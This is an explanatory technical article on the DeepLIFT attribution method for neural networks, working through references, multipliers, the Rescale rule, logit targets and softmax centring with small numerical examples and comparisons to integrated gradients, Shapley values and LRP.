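# DeepLIFT: multipliers, the Rescale and RevealCancel rules, and what they explain about a neural network's output

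## Attributing a network's output to its inputs, and the idea of a reference

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. For one input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, it gives every pixel or DNA letter a number that measures its contribution to the output. A set of these numbers is called an attribution. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented the method in its full form in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT's central idea is to measure everything against a second input, the reference, which the user chooses.

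Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the practical example of a network that predicts an illness from a scan, where the doctor would like to know which part of the image led to the prediction. They say the main difficulty is that when an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. Much of the argument about DeepLIFT uses very small networks because anyone can work out by hand what each input did in a network of two or three units.

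### Units, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, each carried out by a unit. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. A nonlinear function then turns z into the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. One of the most popular choices is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

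ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Without some nonlinear step, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, however many layers it had.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, the preprint that first described DeepLIFT, began with a network small enough to follow on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden unit h and an output y. These weights reproduce its numbers:

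h = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

y = 0.1 + 0.2h

With both inputs at 0, the pre-activation of h is 2, so h = 2 and y = 0.5. With both inputs at −1, the pre-activation is −1 − 2 + 2 = −1. The ReLU sets h to 0, so y = 0.1.

The derivative of y with respect to x₁, written ∂y/∂x₁, is the rate at which y changes when x₁ changes by a tiny amount and x₂ is held fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input. At (0, 0) the gradient of the small network is (0.2, 0.4), because x₂ has twice the weight of x₁ in the input to h. At (−1, −1) it is (0, 0), because the pre-activation is below zero and a tiny change to either input leaves the ReLU's output at 0.

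Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate gradients. It starts at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule to combine each step's derivative with those of the steps after it, so one backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs. Engineers mostly use it in training, to find how the network's error depends on its weights. In attribution, the trained weights stay fixed, and the goal is to find how an output depends on the inputs.

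### Three other ways to divide the credit

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each input feature, relative to a baseline input, also called a reference. They argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame an event on a cause are comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For a network, the baseline is the input that represents the cause's absence. The comparisons below between DeepLIFT and three other methods use F for the network's output as a function of its input, x for the actual input and r for the reference.

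Gradient×input is the simplest. The score of feature i is

xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This follows a long-standing practice for linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. In the small network at (−1, −1), both derivatives are 0, so both scores are too, although the output has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

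(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In the small network, with (0, 0) as the reference and (−1, −1) as the input, the pre-activation is 2 − 3α, which stays positive for the first two thirds of the path. The gradient is (0.2, 0.4) on that stretch and zero afterwards, so its averages are 0.133 and 0.267. Multiplying these by −1, the change in each input, gives scores of −0.133 and −0.267, which add up to −0.4, the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the change in the output if the network's function is smooth almost everywhere, and they call this property completeness.

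The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. For a network, the features are the players. Set all features to their reference values, switch them one at a time to their actual values, and note how much the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect over all possible orders of switching. With two features there are only two orders, and Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write the result out as

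φ₁ = ½[F(x₁, x₂) − F(r₁, x₂)] + ½[F(x₁, r₂) − F(r₁, r₂)]

In the small network, switching x₁ first lowers the output by 0.2. Switching it second changes nothing, because switching x₂ has already lowered the pre-activation to 0. The average for x₁ is therefore −0.1, and the same calculation for x₂ gives −0.3.

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation. The number of orders grows as n! for n inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

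A feature's score also depends on what "switching a feature off" means. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several definitions. One averages the model's output over the training examples that share the values of the features still switched on. When they applied it to a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the seven unused features received nonzero scores. Their preferred definition, which is the one meant here, sets a switched-off feature to its value in a fixed reference input, and it gave those seven features scores of exactly zero.

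### What DeepLIFT compares

A gradient describes how the output changes when an input moves slightly from its current value. DeepLIFT attributes to the inputs the difference between the output and its value on the reference input. The two approaches can give very different results. At (−1, −1), a slight movement doesn't change the small network's output, but that output is 0.4 lower than at (0, 0), and something about the inputs must account for the difference.

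The reference should be some neutral or default input for the problem at hand. For pictures of white handwritten digits on black, Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-black image; DNA has no such obvious blank, and a later section deals with how researchers choose references there. Once the user has picked the reference input, nothing else remains to choose. One ordinary forward pass of the network on that input produces an activation in every unit, and this number is the unit's reference activation. A second forward pass, on the actual input, produces the activations to compare with it. For a unit t with reference activation t⁰, the difference-from-reference is

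Δt = t − t⁰

In the small network the two passes give:

| | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| y | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

DeepLIFT then divides the last number among the inputs. A contribution score C is the share of the output's difference-from-reference that the method assigns to the difference-from-reference of one unit. Shrikumar and colleagues require the shares to add up:

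C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

They call this summation-to-delta. It is the same requirement as completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. It holds for the input features and for any hidden layer that all information must pass through to reach t. In the example, h by itself is such a layer, so its contribution to y must be the full −0.4.

Summation-to-delta does not settle how to split the total. Scores of −0.4 and 0 would satisfy it just as well as −0.2 and −0.2. The split comes from DeepLIFT's rules for the individual steps of a network, which work with multipliers (a contribution score divided by the difference-from-reference it belongs to) and which the next section derives. For the small network they give x₁ one third of the drop and x₂ two thirds, in line with the weights of 1 and 2. Here are all four methods side by side:

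| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.133 | −0.267 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.133 | −0.267 | −0.4 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide here because the network has only one nonlinear unit. In larger networks they can part.

Both DeepLIFT scores are negative, which newcomers often misread as meaning that the inputs are unimportant. In the notes to Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT* code, the developers explain that a negative score means the input helped move the output below its reference value. Inputs with little influence on the output have scores near zero.

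### A linear model, where the methods agree

The disagreements in the table come from the ReLU. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show what happens without one. Their example is a model of the capital C that an investor will hold in ten years, given two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Suppose x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, so the model's output is $115,000. With a reference of zero for both investments, gradient×input attributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 to the first and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 to the second. (The paper gives $1,000 for the second, evidently by mistake, since the attributions would then not add up to the output.) Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line, gives the same result because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. The Shapley value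 of x₁ is also $105,000, because raising x₁ from zero to $100,000 adds that amount whether x₂ is zero or $1,000. DeepLIFT multiplies each weight by its input's difference from reference and gives the same two figures.

It is easy to confuse the investment that would return the most on an extra dollar with the one that contributed most to the total. In this example, an extra dollar returns $10 in x₂ and $1.05 in x₁, so the gradient alone shows that an investor should put it into x₂. But most of the $115,000 came from x₁. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contributions global ones, and the two rank the investments in opposite order.

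The four methods no longer agree if the investor compares the plan with an alternative in which x₁ is $80,000 and x₂ is still $1,000. The model's output on this reference is $94,000, which is $21,000 less than its output on the plan. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all assign the whole difference to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Gradient×input still assigns $105,000 to x₁ and $10,000 to x₂ because, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, it has a built-in reference of all zeros. All four methods therefore agree only if the reference is zero, or if the gradient is multiplied by the difference from the reference instead of the raw input. The model is very sensitive to x₂, and its score is zero only because x₂ has the same value in both scenarios. A score near zero means that an input has little influence on this particular comparison.

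Adding a constant term would not change any of this. If the investor also held a fixed $5,000, it would be included in both the actual output and the reference output, so it would cancel in the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues prove more generally in their 2016 preprint that, for a weighted sum with any bias, Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + ….

Ancona and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better method could restore the agreement for networks with ReLUs. They require the scores of any group of features to add up to the change in output when the whole group is reset to its reference value, here zero. They prove that gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT meet this requirement for groups of every size only when the model is linear or behaves as if it were. In the small network, starting from (−1, −1), resetting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 0.1, resetting x₂ alone raises it by 0.2,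 and resetting both raises it by 0.4. No pair of scores can match all three results, because 0 and 0.2 do not add up to 0.4. One number per feature is too little to record how features act together, so no attribution method can meet the requirement for every group when they interact. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients meet it for the full set of features, but not always for smaller groups.

### From the preprint to the conference paper

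The 2016 preprint already contained the reference, the contribution scores and summation-to-delta. Its only rule for nonlinear functions with one input, such as the ReLU, was to divide the change in the function's output by the change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues later named this the Rescale rule. They presented a fuller version of the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney in August 2017, and the preprint's abstract now directs readers to that version. It adds an optional RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, because the Rescale rule can hide an input whose effect another input cancels.

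Both versions are called DeepLIFT, so later work under that name may cover only one of them. Ancona and colleagues, for instance, analyse and test DeepLIFT only with the older Rescale rule, so their findings don't apply to RevealCancel.

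## A network whose output levels off: multipliers, the chain rule and the Rescale rule

To show what the Rescale rule is for, Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs whose output stops rising at 1:

z = 1 − i₁ − i₂

h = ReLU(z)

y = 1 − h

When i₁ + i₂ is below 1, the output y equals that sum. For any larger sum, z is negative, h is 0 and y stays at 1. A network that detects a pattern in DNA could level off like this if a sequence contains two copies of the pattern and one is enough for a confident prediction.

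With (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the actual input, the two forward passes give:

| | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output rose from 0 to 1, so the inputs' scores should sum to 1. But the ReLU is flat at z = −1, as it was in the earlier small network, so both derivatives and both gradient×input scores are 0. This is saturation, where the output doesn't change when the inputs change slightly.

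A bigger change to one input doesn't help either. Many researchers measure importance by altering one input at a time and running the network again. With images they cover up a patch, and with DNA they swap a single letter, a technique called in-silico mutagenesis. But if i₁ goes back to 0 while i₂ stays at 1, z only rises from −1 to 0, h is still 0 and y is still 1. The same happens with i₂. The output changes only when both inputs go back to 0 together. Shrikumar, in *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning*, points out that avoiding saturation with this method means altering combinations of inputs, which takes more computation. A sequence of 200 letters has 19,900 pairs of positions, and pairs would not be enough if the sequence held three copies of the pattern.

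Two older variants of backpropagation, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail here for another reason. Both drop any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU on the way back. Since y falls when h rises, the signal that arrives at this ReLU is −1, and the inputs get nothing. (A later passage of the 2017 paper gives the derivative of y with respect to h as 0. That is a slip: it is −1 everywhere, and the zero is the derivative of the ReLU.)

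### Multipliers

DeepLIFT works backwards from the output, as backpropagation does, but with multipliers in place of derivatives. The multiplier of a unit x for a later unit t is x's contribution score divided by x's difference-from-reference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

Anyone who has the multiplier can get the score C(x, t) back by multiplying it by Δx.

Shrikumar and colleagues compare the multiplier to a partial derivative, which is also a change in t divided by a change in x, but for an infinitely small change. For a function of one input, the derivative is the slope of the curve at one point, while the multiplier is the slope of the straight line that joins the reference point to the actual point. In the example, h as a function of z has slope 1 at the reference and slope 0 at the actual input, while the line between the two points has slope ½.

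With several inputs, the analogy between multipliers and partial derivatives is looser. A multiplier describes the share of a joint change that DeepLIFT's rules assign to one input. You can't check it by moving that input back to its reference value, the way you can check a partial derivative by moving an input slightly, because the output of this network would not change.

### The chain rule for multipliers

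In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues start from a rule of proportion. If x accounts for 30% of a hidden unit's difference-from-reference, then x also gets 30% of whatever that hidden unit contributes to t. When several hidden units h₁, h₂, … lie between x and t, the shares add up:

C(x, t) = Σⱼ [C(x, hⱼ) / Δhⱼ] × C(hⱼ, t)

By the definition of a multiplier, C(hⱼ, t) is m(hⱼ, t) × Δhⱼ. Putting that in cancels each Δhⱼ, and dividing both sides by Δx leaves the chain rule for multipliers:

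m(x, t) = Σⱼ m(x, hⱼ) × m(hⱼ, t)

The multiplier from x to t is the product of the multipliers along each route between them, summed over all routes. Derivatives combine in the same way, so one backward pass is enough to compute multipliers too.

Δhⱼ cancels, which is also why the method tracks multipliers and not the scores themselves. Suppose a hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The hidden unit's difference-from-reference is 0, although x₁ contributed +1 and x₂ contributed −1. The rule of proportion would divide by this zero, but the multipliers are 1 and −1, so the calculation can continue.

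All this would be of little use if the scores stopped adding up after a few layers. The proof that they don't needs only that they add up within each layer:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, hⱼ) × Δxᵢ = Δhⱼ, for every hidden unit hⱼ

Σⱼ m(hⱼ, t) × Δhⱼ = Δt

The scores of the inputs for t then add up as follows.

1. By the definition of a multiplier, the sum of the scores is Σᵢ m(xᵢ, t) × Δxᵢ.
2. The chain rule turns this into Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, hⱼ) × m(hⱼ, t) × Δxᵢ.
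3. The order of adding makes no difference, so group the terms by hidden unit: Σⱼ m(hⱼ, t) × [Σᵢ m(xᵢ, hⱼ) × Δxᵢ].
4. By the first condition, the bracket is Δhⱼ, which leaves Σⱼ m(hⱼ, t) × Δhⱼ.
5. By the second condition, this is Δt.

For a deeper network, the same argument applies again at each further layer.

The proof does not show that the chain rule splits credit correctly between the inputs. The chain rule for derivatives is a theorem of calculus, but multipliers follow a chain rule because DeepLIFT defines them that way. Shrikumar and colleagues say only that this definition is consistent with summation-to-delta. Ancona and colleagues note that average slopes do not generally combine by a chain rule, and the main objection to DeepLIFT is based on this.

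### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

The chain rule needs a multiplier for each step of the network. The networks described so far have only two kinds of step, the weighted sum and the nonlinear function.

For a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the bias cancels in the difference, as the fixed $5,000 did in the investment example:

Δz = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …

Each input's contribution is its own term, wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. This is the Linear rule. It covers fully connected layers and also convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions. (The 2017 version also keeps the positive and negative terms apart, which makes a difference only with the RevealCancel rule.)

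For a nonlinear function with one input, h = f(z), there is nothing to divide. Summation-to-delta requires the whole of Δh to go to z, so the multiplier must be

m(z, h) = Δh / Δz

This is the Rescale rule. The name fits because the rule scales the contributions of all of z's inputs by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same.

For a ReLU, the factor is the fraction of the interval between the reference and actual pre-activations that lies above zero. It is 1 if both are positive and 0 if both are negative. In the saturated network, z goes from 1 to −1, so half of the interval lies above zero and the multiplier is ½.

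Sigmoid and tanh functions, which are common in recurrent networks, level off at both ends, so they saturate too. The sigmoid is

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At z = 10, its derivative is about 0.000045. With a reference of z = 0, where σ is 0.5, the Rescale multiplier is (0.99995 − 0.5) / 10, or about 0.05, roughly a thousand times larger than the derivative.

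When z is very close to its reference value, the rule divides one tiny number by another. Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient there instead, because the ratio approaches the derivative as z approaches its reference value.

### The backward pass

The saturated network now takes only a few lines. Start at the output and work back:

- y = 1 − h is a weighted sum with weight −1, so m(h, y) = −1.
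- h = ReLU(z) fell by 1 while z fell by 2, so m(z, h) = ½.
- z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ has a weight of −1 for each input, so m(i₁, z) = m(i₂, z) = −1.

The chain rule gives each input a multiplier of (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input rose by 1, so each score is ½, and the two scores add up to the output's full rise of 1.

The same procedure produces the scores in the earlier small network, h = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) and y = 0.1 + 0.2h. The pre-activation fell from 2 to −1. Two thirds of that drop lies above zero, so the multiplier of x₁ is 1 × ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.133 and that of x₂ is twice as large. Both inputs fell by 1, so their scores are −0.133 and −0.267.

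For any network made of weighted sums and one-input nonlinear functions, the whole algorithm is:

1. Choose the reference input and the unit to explain.
2. Run the network on the reference and store every pre-activation and activation.
3. Run it on the actual input and store the same values.
4. Subtract the first set from the second to get all the differences-from-reference.
5. Give each weighted sum its weights as multipliers, and each nonlinear function its change in output divided by its change in input (or its derivative, if the input has hardly changed).
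6. Set the multiplier of the chosen unit for itself to 1 and work backwards with the chain rule until every input has a multiplier.
7. Multiply each input's multiplier by its difference-from-reference.
8. Check that the scores add up to the change in the chosen unit.

In the saturated network each input has only one route to the output. A network with two hidden units shows the chain rule adding up routes:

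p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

q = ReLU(2 − x₁)

t = 3p + q

On the reference (0, 0), p is 0, q is 2 and t is 2. On the input (2, 1), p is 2, q is 0 and t is 6, a rise of 4. The pre-activation of p rose by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output rose by 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The pre-activation and output of q both fell from 2 to 0, so its multiplier is 1. For x₁, the route through p contributes 1 × ⅔ × 3 = 2 to the multiplier and the route through q contributes (−1) × 1 × 1 = −1. The multiplier of x₁ is therefore 1, and since x₁ rose by 2, its score is 2. x₂ affects the output only through p, so its multiplier is 2, and since x₂ rose by 1, its score is also 2. The two scores add up to 4, the rise in t. The score of x₁ combines +4 through p with −2 through q, but the final attribution shows only the total.

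DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features the input has. Explaining many inputs against the same reference requires only one reference pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists DeepLIFT as needing one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients as needing K of each, where K is the number of points on the path.

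DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is also easy to program. Ancona and colleagues prove that it is the same as running ordinary backpropagation with the ratio Δh/Δz in place of each nonlinear function's derivative, then multiplying the result by the inputs' differences-from-reference. Any software that can calculate gradients can therefore run it if the user overrides those derivatives. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, implements it this way.

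DeepLIFT runs the network only on the reference and the actual input, whereas integrated gradients also needs gradients at points in between, which may not be possible inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the Rescale rule to models that detect attacks in network traffic, where some features are discrete. The paper changes only the rule's reference, and it notes that the method never scores an interpolated value of a discrete feature.

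### What a score of 0.5 means

In the saturated network, integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give 0.5 to each input. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. For the Shapley value, whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input averages 0.5 over the two orders.

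The Rescale multiplier is the average slope of the nonlinear function between the reference and the actual pre-activation, as Ancona and colleagues describe it. In a network with one hidden layer, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the path that integrated gradients uses, so integrated gradients averages the same slopes and agrees with DeepLIFT. With a second hidden layer, the rates are no longer constant, and the methods can differ.

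The Rescale rule agrees with the Shapley values here only because of the numbers chosen. If i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1 instead, z falls from 1 to −3. Only a quarter of that drop is above zero, and the Rescale rule gives 0.75 to i₁ and 0.25 to i₂. The Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5, because either input alone would have brought the output to 1. DeepLIFT gives i₁ three times as much credit because it is three times as large, although the extra size made no difference to the output.

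A user also can't infer from a score of 0.5 how much the output would change if that input were removed. The purely linear network y = 0.5i₁ + 0.5i₂ has the same scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), but removing i₁ from it would lower the output by 0.5. The scores alone therefore don't show whether either input is enough on its own to produce the full output or each contributes half of it.

### Why the scores usually explain the logit

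Networks that make a yes-or-no prediction usually end in a sigmoid, which turns the last pre-activation into a probability p. That pre-activation, called the logit, equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The user has to decide in step 1 whether to explain the probability or the logit.

Shrikumar and colleagues show in the preprint what can go wrong with the probability. Let the logit be x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 0 on the reference. The reference probability is then σ(0) = 0.5, so the output can rise by 0.5 at most. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the entire rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is again almost exactly 1, but now the two inputs have to share the 0.5, and each gets 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved although x₁ is the same and the evidence has become stronger. For the logit, the score of x₁ is 100 in both cases. (The 2017 paper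 repeats the example with a slip: it puts the saturated output in the second case close to 0 when it should be close to 1.)

The halving would mislead anyone who compares scores across many inputs, so the DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logit. Kundaje Lab's notes on its code give the same advice for sigmoid and softmax outputs. A network that predicts a quantity through a plain weighted sum has no final nonlinear function to avoid, so the user explains the output itself.

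The same dilution happens inside a network, where this remedy isn't available. In the saturated network, i₁ gets a score of 1 when it is the only input equal to 1, but 0.5 when i₂ is also 1. The ReLU that causes this is a hidden unit, and the scores have to pass through it.

The choice of target matters more when a model is confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) deals with decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. In its example of two redundant cues, removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper's method, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, therefore explains the log-odds. The paper also predicts that this will backfire on inputs where the model is not confident, because log-odds magnify differences between very small probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds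 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

Methods that use plain gradients have a stronger reason than DeepLIFT to avoid using the probability as the target, because their signal nearly disappears where DeepLIFT's is only diluted. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying incomplete data of several kinds, analyzes a common alternative target, the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability p. Its derivative with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, which is only −0.01 when p is 0.99. The logit's derivative with respect to itself is always 1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) chooses logits for language models for similar reasons, and adds that an error at the final step would spread through the whole network.

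One recent test, however, favored the probability over the logit. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the probability by default and tried the logit as a check. Using the logit lowered the method's quality score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average. The paper attributes this to gradients along the path becoming tiny or unstable when logits saturate. DeepLIFT takes no gradients along a path, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to test the choice of target for each method.

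### Centring the scores of a softmax output

A network that chooses among n classes has one logit per class and usually ends in a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + … + e^(yₙ))

Explaining a softmax's logits can give a score to a feature that has no effect on the prediction. If a feature adds the same amount c to every logit, the factor e^c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities don't change. DeepLIFT would still give the feature a score of c for every class.

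Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average score over all classes from its score for each class:

C′ᵢ = Cᵢ − (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

A feature with scores of 5, 5 and 5 for three classes then gets 0, 0 and 0, and one with 6, 3 and 0 gets 3, 0 and −3. Across features, the centred scores for a class add up to the change in its logit relative to the average logit.

Centring the scores directly takes a backward pass for every class. The preprint describes a shortcut that centres the weights leading into the softmax instead. For each unit in the layer before the softmax, it subtracts the mean of the unit's weights to all the classes from each of those weights. By the Linear rule, these weights are the first multipliers in the backward pass, and everything further back is the same for all classes, so a single pass gives centred scores. Kundaje Lab suggests this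 method. Captum's code does no centring, so its users have to do it themselves.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes how misleading an uncentred logit can be. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the raw logit of the target word is around −100. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output's own value rather than its difference from a reference, so it explains what the paper calls an "arbitrary offset". DeepLIFT is less exposed to this problem because an offset that is the same on the reference and the actual input cancels, as a bias does. If the offset differs between the two, it does not cancel, but centring the logit removes it.

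Centring also has a weakness, because the average counts every class equally, however unlikely the class is. Suppose three classes have logits of 5, 4 and −10, giving probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0. If a feature lowers the third logit from −10 to −40 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities barely change. Yet the feature's centred score for the first class is 0 − (0 + 0 − 30) / 3 = 10.

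Starting from the softmax output avoids this. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to a competing logit yₖ is −pᵢpₖ, so a class with almost no probability has almost no influence. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method that propagates from the softmax output, corrected parts of it and extended it to Vision Transformers, a type of image model. It found that the explanations were more closely tied to the model's prediction and better at showing why the model chose one class over others. The drawback is that the softmax output saturates, which using the logit was meant to avoid. When pᵢ is 0.999, all of these derivatives are below 0.001 in size.

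Centring doesn't have this weakness when there are only two classes. The centred logit of the first class is then half of y₁ − y₂, and y₁ − y₂ is the log-odds of the first class against the second. With more classes, a user who wants to know why the network ranked one class above another can subtract the lower class's scores from the higher's. The average over classes cancels, and the differences add up to the change in the log-odds between those two classes.

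## A single ReLU with a threshold: sudden jumps in gradient-based scores

Saturation makes gradients give an input too little credit. They can also give far too much, and a single ReLU with one input is enough to show it:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

The bias of −10 acts as a threshold, so y stays at 0 until x reaches 10 and then rises as fast as x does. Shrikumar and colleagues use this unit with a reference of x = 0, where y is also 0. The bias can also have a gradient×input score if we treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

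| x | y | Gradient×input, score of x | Gradient×input, score of the bias | Rescale multiplier | Rescale score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.333 | 5 |

From the first row to the second, the output rises by only 0.1, but the gradient×input score of x rises from 0 to 10.1. The output is continuous at x = 10, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and gradient×input multiplies that slope by the whole of x. Measuring x from another reference only changes the size of the jump. With a reference of 8, the gradient times the difference-from-reference jumps from 0 to 2 at the threshold.

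In every row, the gradient×input scores of x and the bias add up to y, and this holds for any ReLU network if the scores of all its biases are included. But a heat map shows only the inputs, so its reader would see a score of 10.1 for x when the output is 0.1. The reader would also conclude that x matters about 1.5 times as much at 15 as at 10.1, although the output is 50 times as high. In the DeepLIFT paper's DNA experiment, described in a later section, this effect inflates the scores of weak motifs.

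The Rescale rule gives x a score equal to the change in the output. Integrated gradients does the same here, because the gradient is 1 only on the part of the path above 10. At x = 15, that part is a third of the path, so the score is a third of 15, or 5.

### What happens to the bias

DeepLIFT never gives a bias a score, because biases cancel in the difference-from-reference. A bias still affects the inputs' scores, because it determines how much of the change in the pre-activation passes through the ReLU. If the bias were −5 instead of −10, x = 15 would get a score of 10 instead of 5. The score therefore measures x's contribution given this threshold. That is usually what a user wants to know, since the threshold is a fixed part of the network. But the scores alone can't show that a high threshold reduced the output.

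### When the pre-activation has hardly moved

The Rescale multiplier Δh/Δz is undefined when Δz is 0, which can happen even if the inputs have changed a lot. One example is h = σ(i₁ − i₂), where σ is the sigmoid, with (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 3) as the input. The two changes cancel, so the pre-activation is 0 for both the reference and the input, and the ratio is 0/0.

DeepLIFT then uses the ordinary derivative, which for a smooth function is the limit of the ratio as Δz approaches 0. The sigmoid's derivative at 0 is 0.25. The ratio is 0.231 for a Δz of 1 and 0.2498 for a Δz of 0.1. Using 0.25 at (3, 3) gives scores of 0.75 and −0.75, which add up to 0, the change in h. A multiplier of 0 would also satisfy summation-to-delta, but it would give both inputs scores of 0, and the scores would jump as soon as the inputs differed slightly.

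Because of rounding, software also needs the derivative when Δz is tiny but not zero. Captum switches to it when the change in a function's input is smaller than a limit called eps, which is 10⁻¹⁰ by default according to its documentation. That limit looks low for single-precision arithmetic, where neighboring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If z moves from 0 to 10⁻⁷, the sigmoid should rise by 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is less than half the gap, so the result rounds to 0.5 and the computed ratio is 0 instead of 0.25. When large inputs nearly cancel, this error would affect their scores, which is a reason to set eps higher.

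### The same jump in layer-wise relevance propagation

A plain gradient jumps at a ReLU's threshold. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the same problem affects a method that doesn't appear to use gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the value of the output and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its pre-activation. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight into unit j, and zⱼ the pre-activation of j with the bias included, the basic rule is

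Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged. Most implementations also add a small number ε, the stabilizer, to the absolute value of the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero.

Leave the stabilizer out and apply the rule twice, from an output k through a layer of hidden ReLUs j to an input i. The relevance of the output is its own value, zₖ, so

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × zₖ

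The two zₖ cancel. A ReLU that is switched on has an activation equal to its pre-activation, so aⱼ and zⱼ cancel as well. One that is switched off has aⱼ = 0 and passes nothing back. This leaves

Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, summed over the hidden units that are switched on

The sum is the derivative of the output with respect to input i, so the whole expression is gradient×input. The same cancellation occurs with further layers.

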